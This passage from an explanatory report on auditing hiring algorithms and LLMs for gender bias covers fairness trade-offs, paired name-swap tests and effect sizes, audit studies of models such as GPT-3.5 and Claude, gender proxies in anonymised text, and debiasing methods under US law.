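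The last column of the table shows a related conflict. A pass is better evidence of ability for a woman than for a man, even though the error rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that a pass must differ in this way whenever an imperfect test has equal error rates in groups with different true rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. If the true rates differ and prediction is imperfect, such a score can't meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same probability in both groups, people who would do well have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who wouldn't.

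These results undermine the inference that if women and men are selected at equal rates, equally able women and men are treated alike. If the proportion of able candidates differs between women and men, and the scores are at all informative about ability, equal selection rates require different error rates. Some equally able women and men therefore have different chances of passing.

The size of the conflict depends on the difference in true rates, so a vendor can't use the same mathematics to excuse every gap. If 51% of women and 49% of men would do well, the scorer in the example would produce selection rates of 50.6% and 49.4%, an impact ratio of 0.98. A vendor that defends a ratio of 0.79 on these grounds therefore needs evidence of a difference in ability of about 20 percentage points, from a measure that doesn't share the scorer's bias.

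## Changing only the signals of gender in the same application

To judge whether a gap between women's and men's scores is due to bias, an auditor needs to know whether the women and men were equally strong candidates. Human ratings and job performance are unreliable measures of that. A paired test avoids the problem by comparing each application with itself. The model scores it once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's, with everything else unchanged.

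Social scientists have tested human decision-makers this way for at least fifty years, often through correspondence experiments, in which they send employers matched applications and count the replies. Software is easier to test because an auditor can run a model on thousands of pairs and score each application independently, whereas a recruiter might notice the same résumé arriving twice.

The gap in mean scores between real women and men who apply combines any difference in their true qualifications with any difference in the model's errors. In a paired test, the "women" and "men" have identical qualifications, so the first difference is zero. Any gap must therefore come from the signals the auditor changed or from random variation in the model's output.

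### Why d_z is not comparable with d

Suppose a model scores four applications in both versions:

| Application | Woman's version | Man's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The mean difference is 0.10 points in favour of women. Researchers often standardise it as

d_z = mean difference within pairs / standard deviation of those differences

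The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, so d_z is 1.22. Cohen's d divides the same 0.10 by the pooled standard deviation of the scores, 0.71, and comes to 0.14. By Cohen's benchmarks, 1.22 would be far above "large" and 0.14 is below "small", although both come from the same eight scores.

The results diverge because the four applications differ from one another much more than the two versions of any one application do. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the standard deviation of the differences as

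√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores and r is the correlation between them. If s₁ and s₂ are equal, then

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

If d is 0.20, d_z is also 0.20 when r is 0.5, but rises to 0.45 when r is 0.9 and to 1.41 when r is 0.99. If a model scored the man's version of every application exactly 0.10 points lower, d_z would be infinite because the differences wouldn't vary.

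Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, describe d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. It reflects how consistent a change is, so a high value can come from a tiny gap that appears in every pair. In his paper on equivalence tests, Lakens notes that nobody has proposed small, medium and large benchmarks for d_z.

d_z is still useful for planning an audit, because multiplying it by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t-value of a paired test. If d is 0.20 and r is 0.9, about 40 applications, each scored twice, give 80% power. A comparison of separate groups would need 393 women and 393 men for the same power.

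### The Texas teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues ran 801 teaching applications through GPT-3.5, and their results illustrate what pairing adds. They first compared pass rates among the real applicants, 67% of whom were women. At a cut-off of 5, the top score, women passed more often than men, although the sample was too small for a precise estimate. At cut-offs of 4 and 3, the two rates were nearly equal. Only about 5% of candidates scored below 3, so the rates at the lowest cut-off could hardly have differed. These impact ratios alone couldn't show whether the model was biased.

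The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. For each combination, they picked 20 names from North Carolina voter records that strongly signalled that race and gender, and drew applicants' names from that list. They changed titles and pronouns to match and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, chosen at random. They also removed references to husbands, wives and parenthood that might contradict the new identity. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's gender and race, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.

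Gaebler and colleagues tested eight LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all available in April 2024. Across the models, women's versions of the applications scored moderately higher than men's. They divided the gaps by the standard deviation of scores in the population, so their results are on the scale of d, not d_z. A later version of the paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), describes the models as "slightly favoring women".

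The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia. Telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines didn't remove it either.

Finally, the researchers scored the real applications with names, pronouns and other obvious signals removed, and the impact ratios changed little, so the names were probably not the main source of the differences among the real applicants. The differences may have come from qualifications, chance or subtler signals in the remaining text, which still allowed fairly accurate predictions of gender.

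### Later experiments

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes a larger experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés. The researchers assigned work experience, education and skills at random, then added names that signalled gender and race. With so many résumés, random assignment makes qualifications almost equal across groups, even though the résumés were not strictly paired. All five LLMs gave women higher scores on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored them about 0.45 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

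That gap is small, but it changed some decisions. About 35% of applicants reached a cut-off of 80. Compared with white men, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass, Black women were 1.7 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. The advantage for women was therefore larger among Black applicants.

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested for two kinds of bias. Level bias means that one gender's versions score lower on average. Spread bias means that one gender's results vary more, which makes the outcome less predictable for those applicants even if the averages are equal. The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, removed gender information, and made three versions of each: one marked "Gender: Male", one marked "Gender: Female" and one unmarked. Ten LLMs scored them from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked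 the three versions of each résumé.

Seven of the ten models showed level bias against men in at least one industry, and none showed spread bias. The gaps were significant in the ranks but not in the raw scores. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because scores vary much more than ranks. Ranking within each résumé removes differences in quality between résumés, much as taking differences within pairs does.

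Ranks also don't show how large a gap is. For their impact ratio, the researchers treat the female and male versions of each résumé as competing for one job. If a model scored every woman's version slightly higher, men would never win and their ratio would be zero, even if the gap were too small to affect a real hiring round. Real applicants don't compete against copies of their own résumés with only the gender changed, so an auditor shouldn't compare this ratio with one based on actual selection rates.

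The Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used 60 American résumés, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote in the standard Japanese format. Five LLMs scored each résumé under 12 women's and 12 men's first names, always with the surname Sato. The jobs were finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. Versions with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, an effect size (d_z) of 0.219.

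| Model | d_z, women minus men |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 (not significant) |

Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect doesn't apply to the d_z of 0.219, although the value is just above it. Scores within each model had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 points, so the corresponding d is only about 0.1. When the researchers told the models to disregard names and gender completely, the gap was 0.137 points, which was not a significant reduction.

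### An average of zero with thousands of changed decisions

The most recent of these audits is by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US and asked each model to answer in one word whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They tested 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and the other two showed no significant gap.

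The table lists eight of the models. The final column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of pairs in which the two versions received different answers.

| Model and release date | Share advanced | Gap, women minus men (percentage points) | Only the woman advanced | Only the man advanced | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | −1.92 | 827 | 1,750 | 5.4% |
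| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | 5.80 | 3,926 | 1,137 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 57% | 1.85 | 1,484 | 597 | 4.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, June 2025 | 45% | 0.03 | 1,886 | 1,873 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 46% | 2.12 | 3,008 | 1,991 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 81% | −0.11 | 1,684 | 1,738 | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | 0.18 | 586 | 499 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 0.67 | 1,531 | 1,208 | 5.7% |

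Most of the gaps are small. The largest is for Claude 3 Haiku, where men have an impact ratio of about 0.79. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from −0.35 to 0.14 percentage points, which is good evidence that the gap is close to zero.

Yet switching the name and gender changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 3,422 pairs, more than the 2,577 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes nearly cancelled out in the newer model, while in the older one they mostly went against women. In either case, an applicant who would have advanced under another name has grounds for complaint, even if someone of the other gender had the opposite result.

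Gender may not have caused all these changes. Models can give different answers to the same text, even on the setting meant to make them consistent. In the Japanese study, 17% of pairs still received different scores after the researchers removed the names, which made the two prompts in each pair identical. A particular name may also affect the score for reasons unrelated to gender. To find out how many changes gender causes, an auditor should also submit identical copies, and pairs in which one woman's name replaces another's, and then see how much more often the score changes when the gender changes.

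In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes checking decisions one at a time. The method rescores each person with gender and related features set to those of the favoured group, then flags cases in which the decision changes. A change of a few points can reverse a decision near the cut-off, but somebody far below it can still be rejected after a much larger change. On census data, human reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed people. Barach tested the method on census and court records, so its performance on applicants' writing is unknown.

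### Why the direction varies

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but their evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model, and other researchers have found that versions of GPT-3.5 favour women.

The answer may depend partly on what the researchers ask. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked several older LLMs how qualified the candidate in each of 120 résumés was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be recommended for hiring, and they generally received higher ratings for qualifications. But most of the models, including GPT-3.5, proposed lower pay for women. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar.

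| Study | What GPT-3.5 produced | Favoured gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Ratings of real teaching applicants from 1 to 5 | Women |
| VoxDev | Scores for invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores for labelled résumés from 0 to 10, then ranked | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Proposed pay | Men |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions on phone screens | Men |

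The studies also used different releases of GPT-3.5, different names and different résumés, so the table can't isolate the effect of the question. It does show that "GPT-3.5 favours women" is not a safe generalisation.

Ranking candidates against each other can give a different result from scoring them separately. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) gave models one man's and one woman's résumé at a time and asked which was stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave men an average rank of 1.11 and women 1.89, so it put the man first about 89% of the time. GPT-4o-mini put the woman first about 75% of the time. The two résumés in each comparison came from different originals, so they differed in more than gender. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favored men in these rankings, was one of the five models that gave women higher scores in the experiment with invented résumés.

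Some screening software uses language models to retrieve the résumés that best match a job, rather than asking a model to judge each applicant. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated such a system in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The models favoured names associated with women only 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. Studies in which a chatbot rated women more highly therefore offer little reassurance to an employer using this kind of search tool.

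Several researchers suspect that the preference for women comes from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Attempts to correct a bias against women may have gone too far. This would fit the preference for women in most newer models, but none of these studies compared the same model before and after post-training. Auditors can't predict the direction of a model's bias from its age or maker, so they need to test the exact version, prompt and kind of application that the employer will use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

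### What a change of name can miss

Wang and colleagues point out that a name can suggest nationality, social background and even political affiliation as well as gender, so a model that scores "Emily" above "Greg" might be responding to any of these. Using many names helps, provided the women's and men's lists don't differ systematically in what else they suggest. The Japanese researchers kept the surname constant and adjusted for the length of first names, because women's first names tend to be shorter in Japanese.

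Wang and colleagues used an explicit gender label instead of names. This removes the ambiguity of names but makes the test less realistic, since few US résumés include such a label. A model might also respond differently to such an obvious cue. An auditor could use both methods and trust the result more if they agree.

A more serious limit is that a model passes automatically if it never receives the information that the auditor changes. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of software that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. If the auditor had changed only those, the two versions of each application would be scored as identical text and the audit would find no gap, even though other features of the text could still lower women's scores. The same problem applies to name swaps on a trained scorer that processes only interview answers, such as PredictiveHire's job-hopping model, because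 applicants rarely have reason to mention their names when describing, for example, a missed deadline.

This also weakens one conclusion of the Japanese study. Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole gap, and the researchers describe this as evidence that names are the main channel through which models infer gender. But the two versions differed only in the name, so removing it was bound to eliminate any systematic gap. The result shows that the software removed the names, but it can't show how the models would treat real women and men whose résumés also differ in wording, hobbies or career history.

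A model that assesses applicants poorly can still pass a paired test or a comparison of averages. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for bias and for the ability to recognise relevant experience. Several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Auditors should therefore also check that scores change when the qualifications do.

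### Heckman's objection

The economist James Heckman, partly in work with Peter Siegelman in the 1990s, argued that matched applications can produce misleading results even when the matching is perfect. Employers care about qualities that an application doesn't show, and they may believe that these vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose a recruiter believes that men and women with the same résumé are equally good on average, but that the men vary more. The recruiter would then think a man more likely to meet a high standard and a woman more likely to meet a low one, as in the earlier example of scores with equal averages and unequal spreads. The recruiter would therefore prefer the man for a demanding job and the woman for an easy one, even though the beliefs and the résumé are the same for both jobs.

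An auditor who sent out résumés of only one quality level would see half of this pattern. The auditor would be right that the name affected the decision, and a recruiter who relies on such beliefs is treating women and men differently. But the test would not show that the employer generally favours men, because stronger résumés or a lower hiring standard could reverse the result.

Hiring scores make this problem easier to deal with because an auditor can see the scores themselves, not only who got a call. The auditor can compare the whole distributions of women's and men's scores, use résumés of varying quality and recalculate the gap at every cut-off. *JobFair* does some of this by testing for spread bias.

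Heckman's objection applies more strongly to experiments that record only "yes" or "no". In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates and DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced 46%. Their gender gaps look similar in size, at −1.92 and 2.12 percentage points. But if the decisions came from bell-shaped underlying scores with equal spreads, those gaps would correspond to a d of −0.12 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias could therefore be more than twice as large, and it might exclude many more women at a stricter standard.

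### Can gender change while all else stays equal?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that researchers are wrong to treat sex as a separate cause that they can change while keeping everything else fixed. In their view, social practices, expectations and relations make up the category of sex, so without them there would be no sex left whose effect a researcher could measure.

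For example, a test that changes only the name leaves a career break for childcare in both versions, but employers may see the break as ordinary for a woman and as a sign of unusual devotion, or a lack of ambition, in a man. Deleting the break doesn't solve the problem, because it removes one of the ways in which being a woman affects a career. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to spouses and parenthood, which made the versions more comparable but meant that their test couldn't detect a penalty for mothers.

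*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the criticism to fairness methods based on how a model would have treated the same person in another social group. Anyone using these methods must first decide which facts to hold fixed. The paper concludes that the methods may require an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

An auditor can reply that a paired test only needs to change the name on an application, not anybody's gender. The test can measure whether the same application scores higher with the name "Emily" than with "Greg". If the score changes, the employer has a difference to explain, whatever gender ultimately is. This reply seems sufficient when the gap holds across many names.

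A score that stays the same when the name changes doesn't show that the model treats women fairly, because much of what makes gender matter in hiring may lie in the parts of the application that the auditor held fixed, such as a childcare break or years of part-time work. No experiment can settle whether these should count as qualifications, because that depends on what employers may reasonably consider.

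Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a different kind of model, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes as a diagram of the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a social category. The model is meant to give people what they need to debate which practices are discriminatory. It could help an auditor decide which features to vary and which to keep fixed, but it doesn't produce a number to compare with a threshold. An auditor who uses a paired test can at least list every signal that changed and every feature that stayed fixed, so that readers can dispute those choices.

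## Gender carried by the wording after names are removed

A résumé without a name may still mention ballet, a fraternity or a job as a receptionist. Features like these are called proxies because they carry information about an applicant's gender without stating it.

A scorer trained on ratings can learn a gender bias without receiving anyone's gender, if both the ratings and the applicants' wording differ by gender. Vendors still often describe a scorer as blind if it never receives names or other personal details. In *Females score higher on chat interviews, yet are hired less*, for example, Sapia.ai calls its interviewer "completely blind" because it analyses only what applicants write.

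Rottman and colleagues give the example of the phrase "my husband". Suppose managers rate women 0.20 points higher than men for the same work, and 10% of women but almost no men use this phrase in their interviews. If there are equal numbers of women and men, people who use the phrase will be rated about 0.1 points higher on average than everyone else. A model fitted to these ratings will therefore tend to give higher scores to people who use the phrase, although it has nothing to do with the job.

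### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

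By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The team edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but had no guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

Some other signals were much less obvious. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An engineer reading the list of terms would have had no particular reason to delete either verb.

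Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides its gender bias, the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report gives no average scores, so we can't tell whether a comparison of averages would have revealed the bias.

### How much gender remains in anonymous text

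Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much information about an applicant's gender remains in a résumé as more of the text is deleted. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms. They matched each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and a similar amount of experience. They then trained classifiers to predict gender, using the matching to keep the classifiers from merely detecting differences between women's and men's careers.

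Their measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's résumé. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Text removed | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weighted word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Weighted word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
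| Also hobbies | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Removing names made a modest difference, and removing hobbies made almost none. A language model that uses context recovered most of what the deletions had hidden, so a résumé that is fairly anonymous to one model may not be to another.

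The last two rows probably overstate how well deletion hides gender. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after removing the revealing features, and a retrained classifier might have found other clues in the remaining text.

Other kinds of text give similar results, including the redacted teaching applications studied by Gaebler and colleagues. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examined letters for applicants to a medical residency programme, with all names and pronouns changed to female ones. Models identified the applicant's gender 63% of the time, and 60% of the time after the researchers masked the most revealing words. The paper describes 63% as well above chance, though how far above depends on the mix of women and men. According to Sapia.ai's *Gender differences in language*, a 2018 study by Foley and Williamson found that recruiters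 could also infer gender from anonymised applications.

### Sapia.ai's study of chat interviews

Sapia.ai has tested whether its scoring method filters out some of this information. Its system converts an applicant's answers into defined features, such as personality traits, drive, accountability and language fluency, and scores those instead of the raw text. One feature, the inclination to change jobs, comes from the job-hopping model described earlier.

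*Mitigating gender bias in structured interview responses* (Jayaratne, Jayatilleke and Dai, 2022) covers 633,413 applicants to two large retailers in the UK and Australia. Each answered five to seven open questions by text chat. The researchers trained one set of models to predict gender from 21 features and another model to predict it from the answers themselves, then tested them on a held-out 10% of applicants.

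The model that used the raw answers identified gender correctly 78.47% of the time, while those that used the features did so about 60% of the time. Because 52.89% of the applicants were women, always guessing "woman" would have been right about that often. The features therefore carry some information about gender, but much less than the answers do.

The researchers conclude that well-defined features make it possible to score applicants "without inducing gender biases". The result does not fully support this conclusion, because a substantial gender gap is still possible at 60% accuracy, depending on how the employer's score weights the features. A smaller problem is that the vendor that sells the method also wrote the study.

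### How negligible differences add up

Suppose a model uses 21 features that are independent of one another within each gender, and that women average a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men on each (d = 0.1). An auditor who checked the features one at a time would call each gap negligible.

Now put all the features on a scale where their standard deviation is 1, and add them up for each applicant. The gap between women's and men's average totals is 21 × 0.1 = 2.1. The standard deviation of the total is only √21 = 4.58, because independent variations partly cancel out. Dividing one by the other gives a combined distance of 0.46. In general, for k independent features,

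D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

To guess gender from the total, we can say "woman" whenever it is above the midpoint between the two averages. If the features follow bell curves and the groups are the same size, the share of correct guesses is

Φ(D / 2)

For 21 features this is Φ(0.23), or 59%, close to the accuracy Sapia.ai reported. A single feature with a d of 0.5 and twenty with no gap would give about the same accuracy, so the match doesn't show that each of Sapia.ai's features has a d of 0.1.

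| Number of independent features, each with d = 0.1 | Combined distance D | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 21 | 0.46 | 59% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 768 | 2.77 | 92% |

The last row uses the length of HireVue's embeddings, but the numbers in a real embedding are not independent. If each pair of the 21 features had a correlation of 0.2, D would fall to 0.20 because the features would partly overlap. Correlation can also make gender easier to detect. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, and women average 0.1 higher on one and 0.1 lower on the other, D is 0.32, compared with 0.14 if the features were independent. D is larger because the difference between the two correlated features varies little from person to person.

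D is also the largest effect size that any weighted sum of the features can have. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a D of about 0.5. If a scorer weighted Sapia.ai's features in the most gendered way possible, the impact ratio would be about 0.37 at a cut-off that passed 10% of the higher-scoring group.

Other weights can make the gap almost disappear. If a model rewards 11 of the 21 features in the example and penalises the other 10 by the same amount, the d of its scores is only 0.02, although every feature is slightly gendered. A comparison of average scores is therefore a poor measure of how much gendered wording a model uses.

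### When a penalty and a reward cancel out

Suppose a scorer takes 0.30 points off any answer containing "I think" and adds 0.30 to any answer containing "our team". Neither phrase is related to the answer's quality. Among women, 40% use "I think" and 50% use "our team", compared with 20% and 30% of men. If using one phrase is unrelated to using the other, the effects are as follows.

| Phrases used | Women | Men | Effect on score |
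|---|---|---|---|
| Only "I think" | 20% | 14% | −0.30 |
| Only "our team" | 30% | 24% | +0.30 |
| Both | 20% | 6% | 0 |
| Neither | 30% | 56% | 0 |
| Average effect | +0.03 | +0.03 | |

The penalty lowers women's average relative to men's by 0.06 points and the reward raises it by the same amount. If women and men would otherwise have scored alike, the mean gap is zero.

Men and women also pass at similar rates. If scores would otherwise have followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.50, a cut-off that passes 10% of women passes 9.6% of men. But the same cut-off passes about 7% of applicants who use neither phrase, 20% of those who use only "our team" and 2% of those who use only "I think".

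The scoring harms the fifth of women who use only "I think", along with a smaller share of men. The reward for "our team" does not help these women, because it goes to other applicants.

Whether this is gender bias depends on the definition. The average error is the same for women and men, so there is no measurement bias between the two groups overall. A man who writes "I think" also loses 0.30 points, so the penalty doesn't depend on the writer's gender. But if the scorer learned the penalty from raters who marked women down, the phrase is a proxy for gender, and women who use it lose points because of the raters' bias. It seems wrong to call the scorer unbiased because other women gained.

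US law also doesn't judge discrimination by group totals alone. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. In 1966 the manufacturer Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with preschool-age children, although it employed men with children that age. Women made up 70–75% of applicants for the job and 75–80% of those hired, and a district court saw no question of bias against women. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgment in 1971. The parallel with the scorer is limited because Martin Marietta openly treated mothers and fathers differently. Still, the case shows that a good overall hiring rate for women doesn't excuse discrimination against some of them.

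*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) used 100 pairs of interview questions and answers to test how LLMs respond to hedging, or tentative language. The LLMs rated hedged answers 25.6% lower on average than unhedged answers with equivalent content. If women in an applicant pool hedge more than men, this penalty would lower their average score unless something else offset it. Auditors can look for offsetting penalties in the same way, by changing a phrase in an answer but not its content.

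### Deleting gendered features

Removing the features that reveal gender can make a screening model less accurate, because some of them also help to predict what the employer wants to know. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second model to predict which applicants recruiters would call back. They could delete gendered features until the AUROC for gender fell to about 0.7 without making the callback predictions worse. Deleting more features did make them worse, and by the time gender was almost undetectable, the callback model was useless for screening.

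Some of that loss may not matter. If recruiters favoured men, a model that stops copying their preference will predict their callbacks less accurately but may choose better employees. The study could not check this because it did not measure job performance. Parasurama and Sedoc also tried word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender stereotypes, but these reduced the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

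Rottman and colleagues had performance ratings for the teachers in their study. Their model used 16,285 features. To reduce gaps by gender, ethnicity and age at the same time, they repeatedly removed the 100 features that contributed most to those gaps relative to their value for prediction, refitting the model each time. After 40 steps, they had removed about a quarter of the features.

### Penalising the gap during training

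Rottman and colleagues' second method keeps all the features but changes what the fitting procedure minimises:

total cost = Σ(rating − score)² + α Σ(weight)² + β Σ(group's average score − overall average score)²

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second discourages large weights, which helps the model predict accurately for new applicants. The third grows as the groups' average scores move apart, and the developer chooses β to set how much this term counts. The procedure needs applicants' genders during training but not when it scores new people.

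| Model | Correlation with performance ratings | Gender gap (d, women minus men) | Ethnic gap (d, Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.065 | −0.617 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.418 | −0.070 | −0.073 |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 0.521 | 0.031 | −0.240 |
| Penalty with β = 100 | 0.482 | 0.018 | −0.046 |

The penalty clearly worked better than removing features. Both methods nearly eliminated the ethnic gap, but removing features cut the share of variation in performance that the model explained by 43%, compared with 25% for the strongest penalty. Removing features also turned a small gender gap in women's favour into one of similar size in men's favour. Both methods reduced several gaps at once, and the original gender gap was small, so these results don't show how much less variation the model would explain if only the gender gap were corrected.

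As the group gaps in scores shrank, the models increasingly underrated groups with higher performance ratings. Women's ratings were slightly higher than men's, so after feature removal women tended to outperform men with the same score by a little more than before. Rottman and colleagues note that this may be desirable if the original gap in ratings came from bias, but less desirable if it reflected real differences in performance.

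A more basic weakness is that the penalty's third term contains only group averages. The procedure can therefore reduce that term by offsetting one gendered phrase with another, as in the "I think" example, while still penalising the first.

Rottman and colleagues argue that their methods are not disparate treatment because gender is not an input to the finished model. But *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) concludes that methods that use group membership only in training still treat the groups differently, though indirectly, when other features are correlated with gender. When those features reveal gender only partly, the methods also discriminate within each group. For example, a model that rewards long hair as a way to help women will also help long-haired men and do nothing for short-haired women.

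*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) provides evidence that neural networks trained to give groups equal outcomes in effect infer group membership to do so. The networks' final internal representations separated people by group, even though group membership was not an input. A vendor that uses a fairness penalty therefore can't assume that its model ignores gender, however small the gap in average scores.

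### The ban on adjusting scores by gender

Adjusting the scores directly would be simpler. A developer could convert each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the applicant's gender. In the earlier example, women average 3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.48, and men average 3.50 with a standard deviation of 0.51. A woman with 4.08 and a man with 4.01 would therefore both get a 1. Women and men would then have the same average and spread, and the ranking within each gender would stay the same.

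Under the U.S. Code (2011), US employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. Rottman and colleagues conclude that developers of hiring tools should also avoid transforming the input features differently for each group.

The law rules out the most transparent method, so developers look for indirect ones. An explicit adjustment would at least treat every woman the same, whereas a penalty during training can close the same gap by helping only some women and is much harder for an applicant to see.

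### Can gender be stripped out at all?

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) argue that vendors who promise to remove gender misunderstand what it is. They describe gender as a system of power that shapes what employers value and how they interpret an applicant's behaviour, and, like Kohler-Hausmann and Hu, they reject the idea that it is a separate attribute. For example, a tool that screens for "culture fit" may reproduce the existing workforce's idea of a good employee even if it hides applicants' personal details. Mackereth told the BBC that the qualities we look for in employees are "inherently bound up with gender and race" (Vallance, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*).

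Drage and Mackereth studied the marketing of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, with some examples from other companies. They did not test how the products work, so they can't show that a particular scorer is unfair, but they do explain why a feature that sounds neutral, such as a personality trait, may not be neutral.

Vendors mostly reply by citing their scoring results. Retorio said it compared average personality scores between women and men, and between other groups, and would adjust its data if it found significant differences. It concluded that its product evaluates people regardless of gender. Sapia.ai reports median scores of 0.51 for women and 0.50 for men among 1.13 million applicants. But the scorer that penalised "I think" would also produce similar averages and medians, so these figures don't answer the objection. The talent-search company Censia was more cautious about its anonymous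 mode, acknowledging that it "can't eliminate bias".

The evidence supports a moderate version of Drage and Mackereth's argument. Sapia.ai's study shows that developers can remove much of the information about gender, but the résumé study shows that removing nearly all of it can make a model useless. Complete removal also isn't obviously the right goal, because some gendered words describe relevant skills. "Forklift" was one of the words most predictive of a man's résumé, but a warehouse manager has good reason to look for people who can drive one. The developer has to show that each gendered feature matters for the job, and comparing average scores can't show that.

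## Results hidden by pooling jobs and groups

An audit that combines applicants for many jobs can miss gaps that exist in each job. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs.

| | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for women |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for men |
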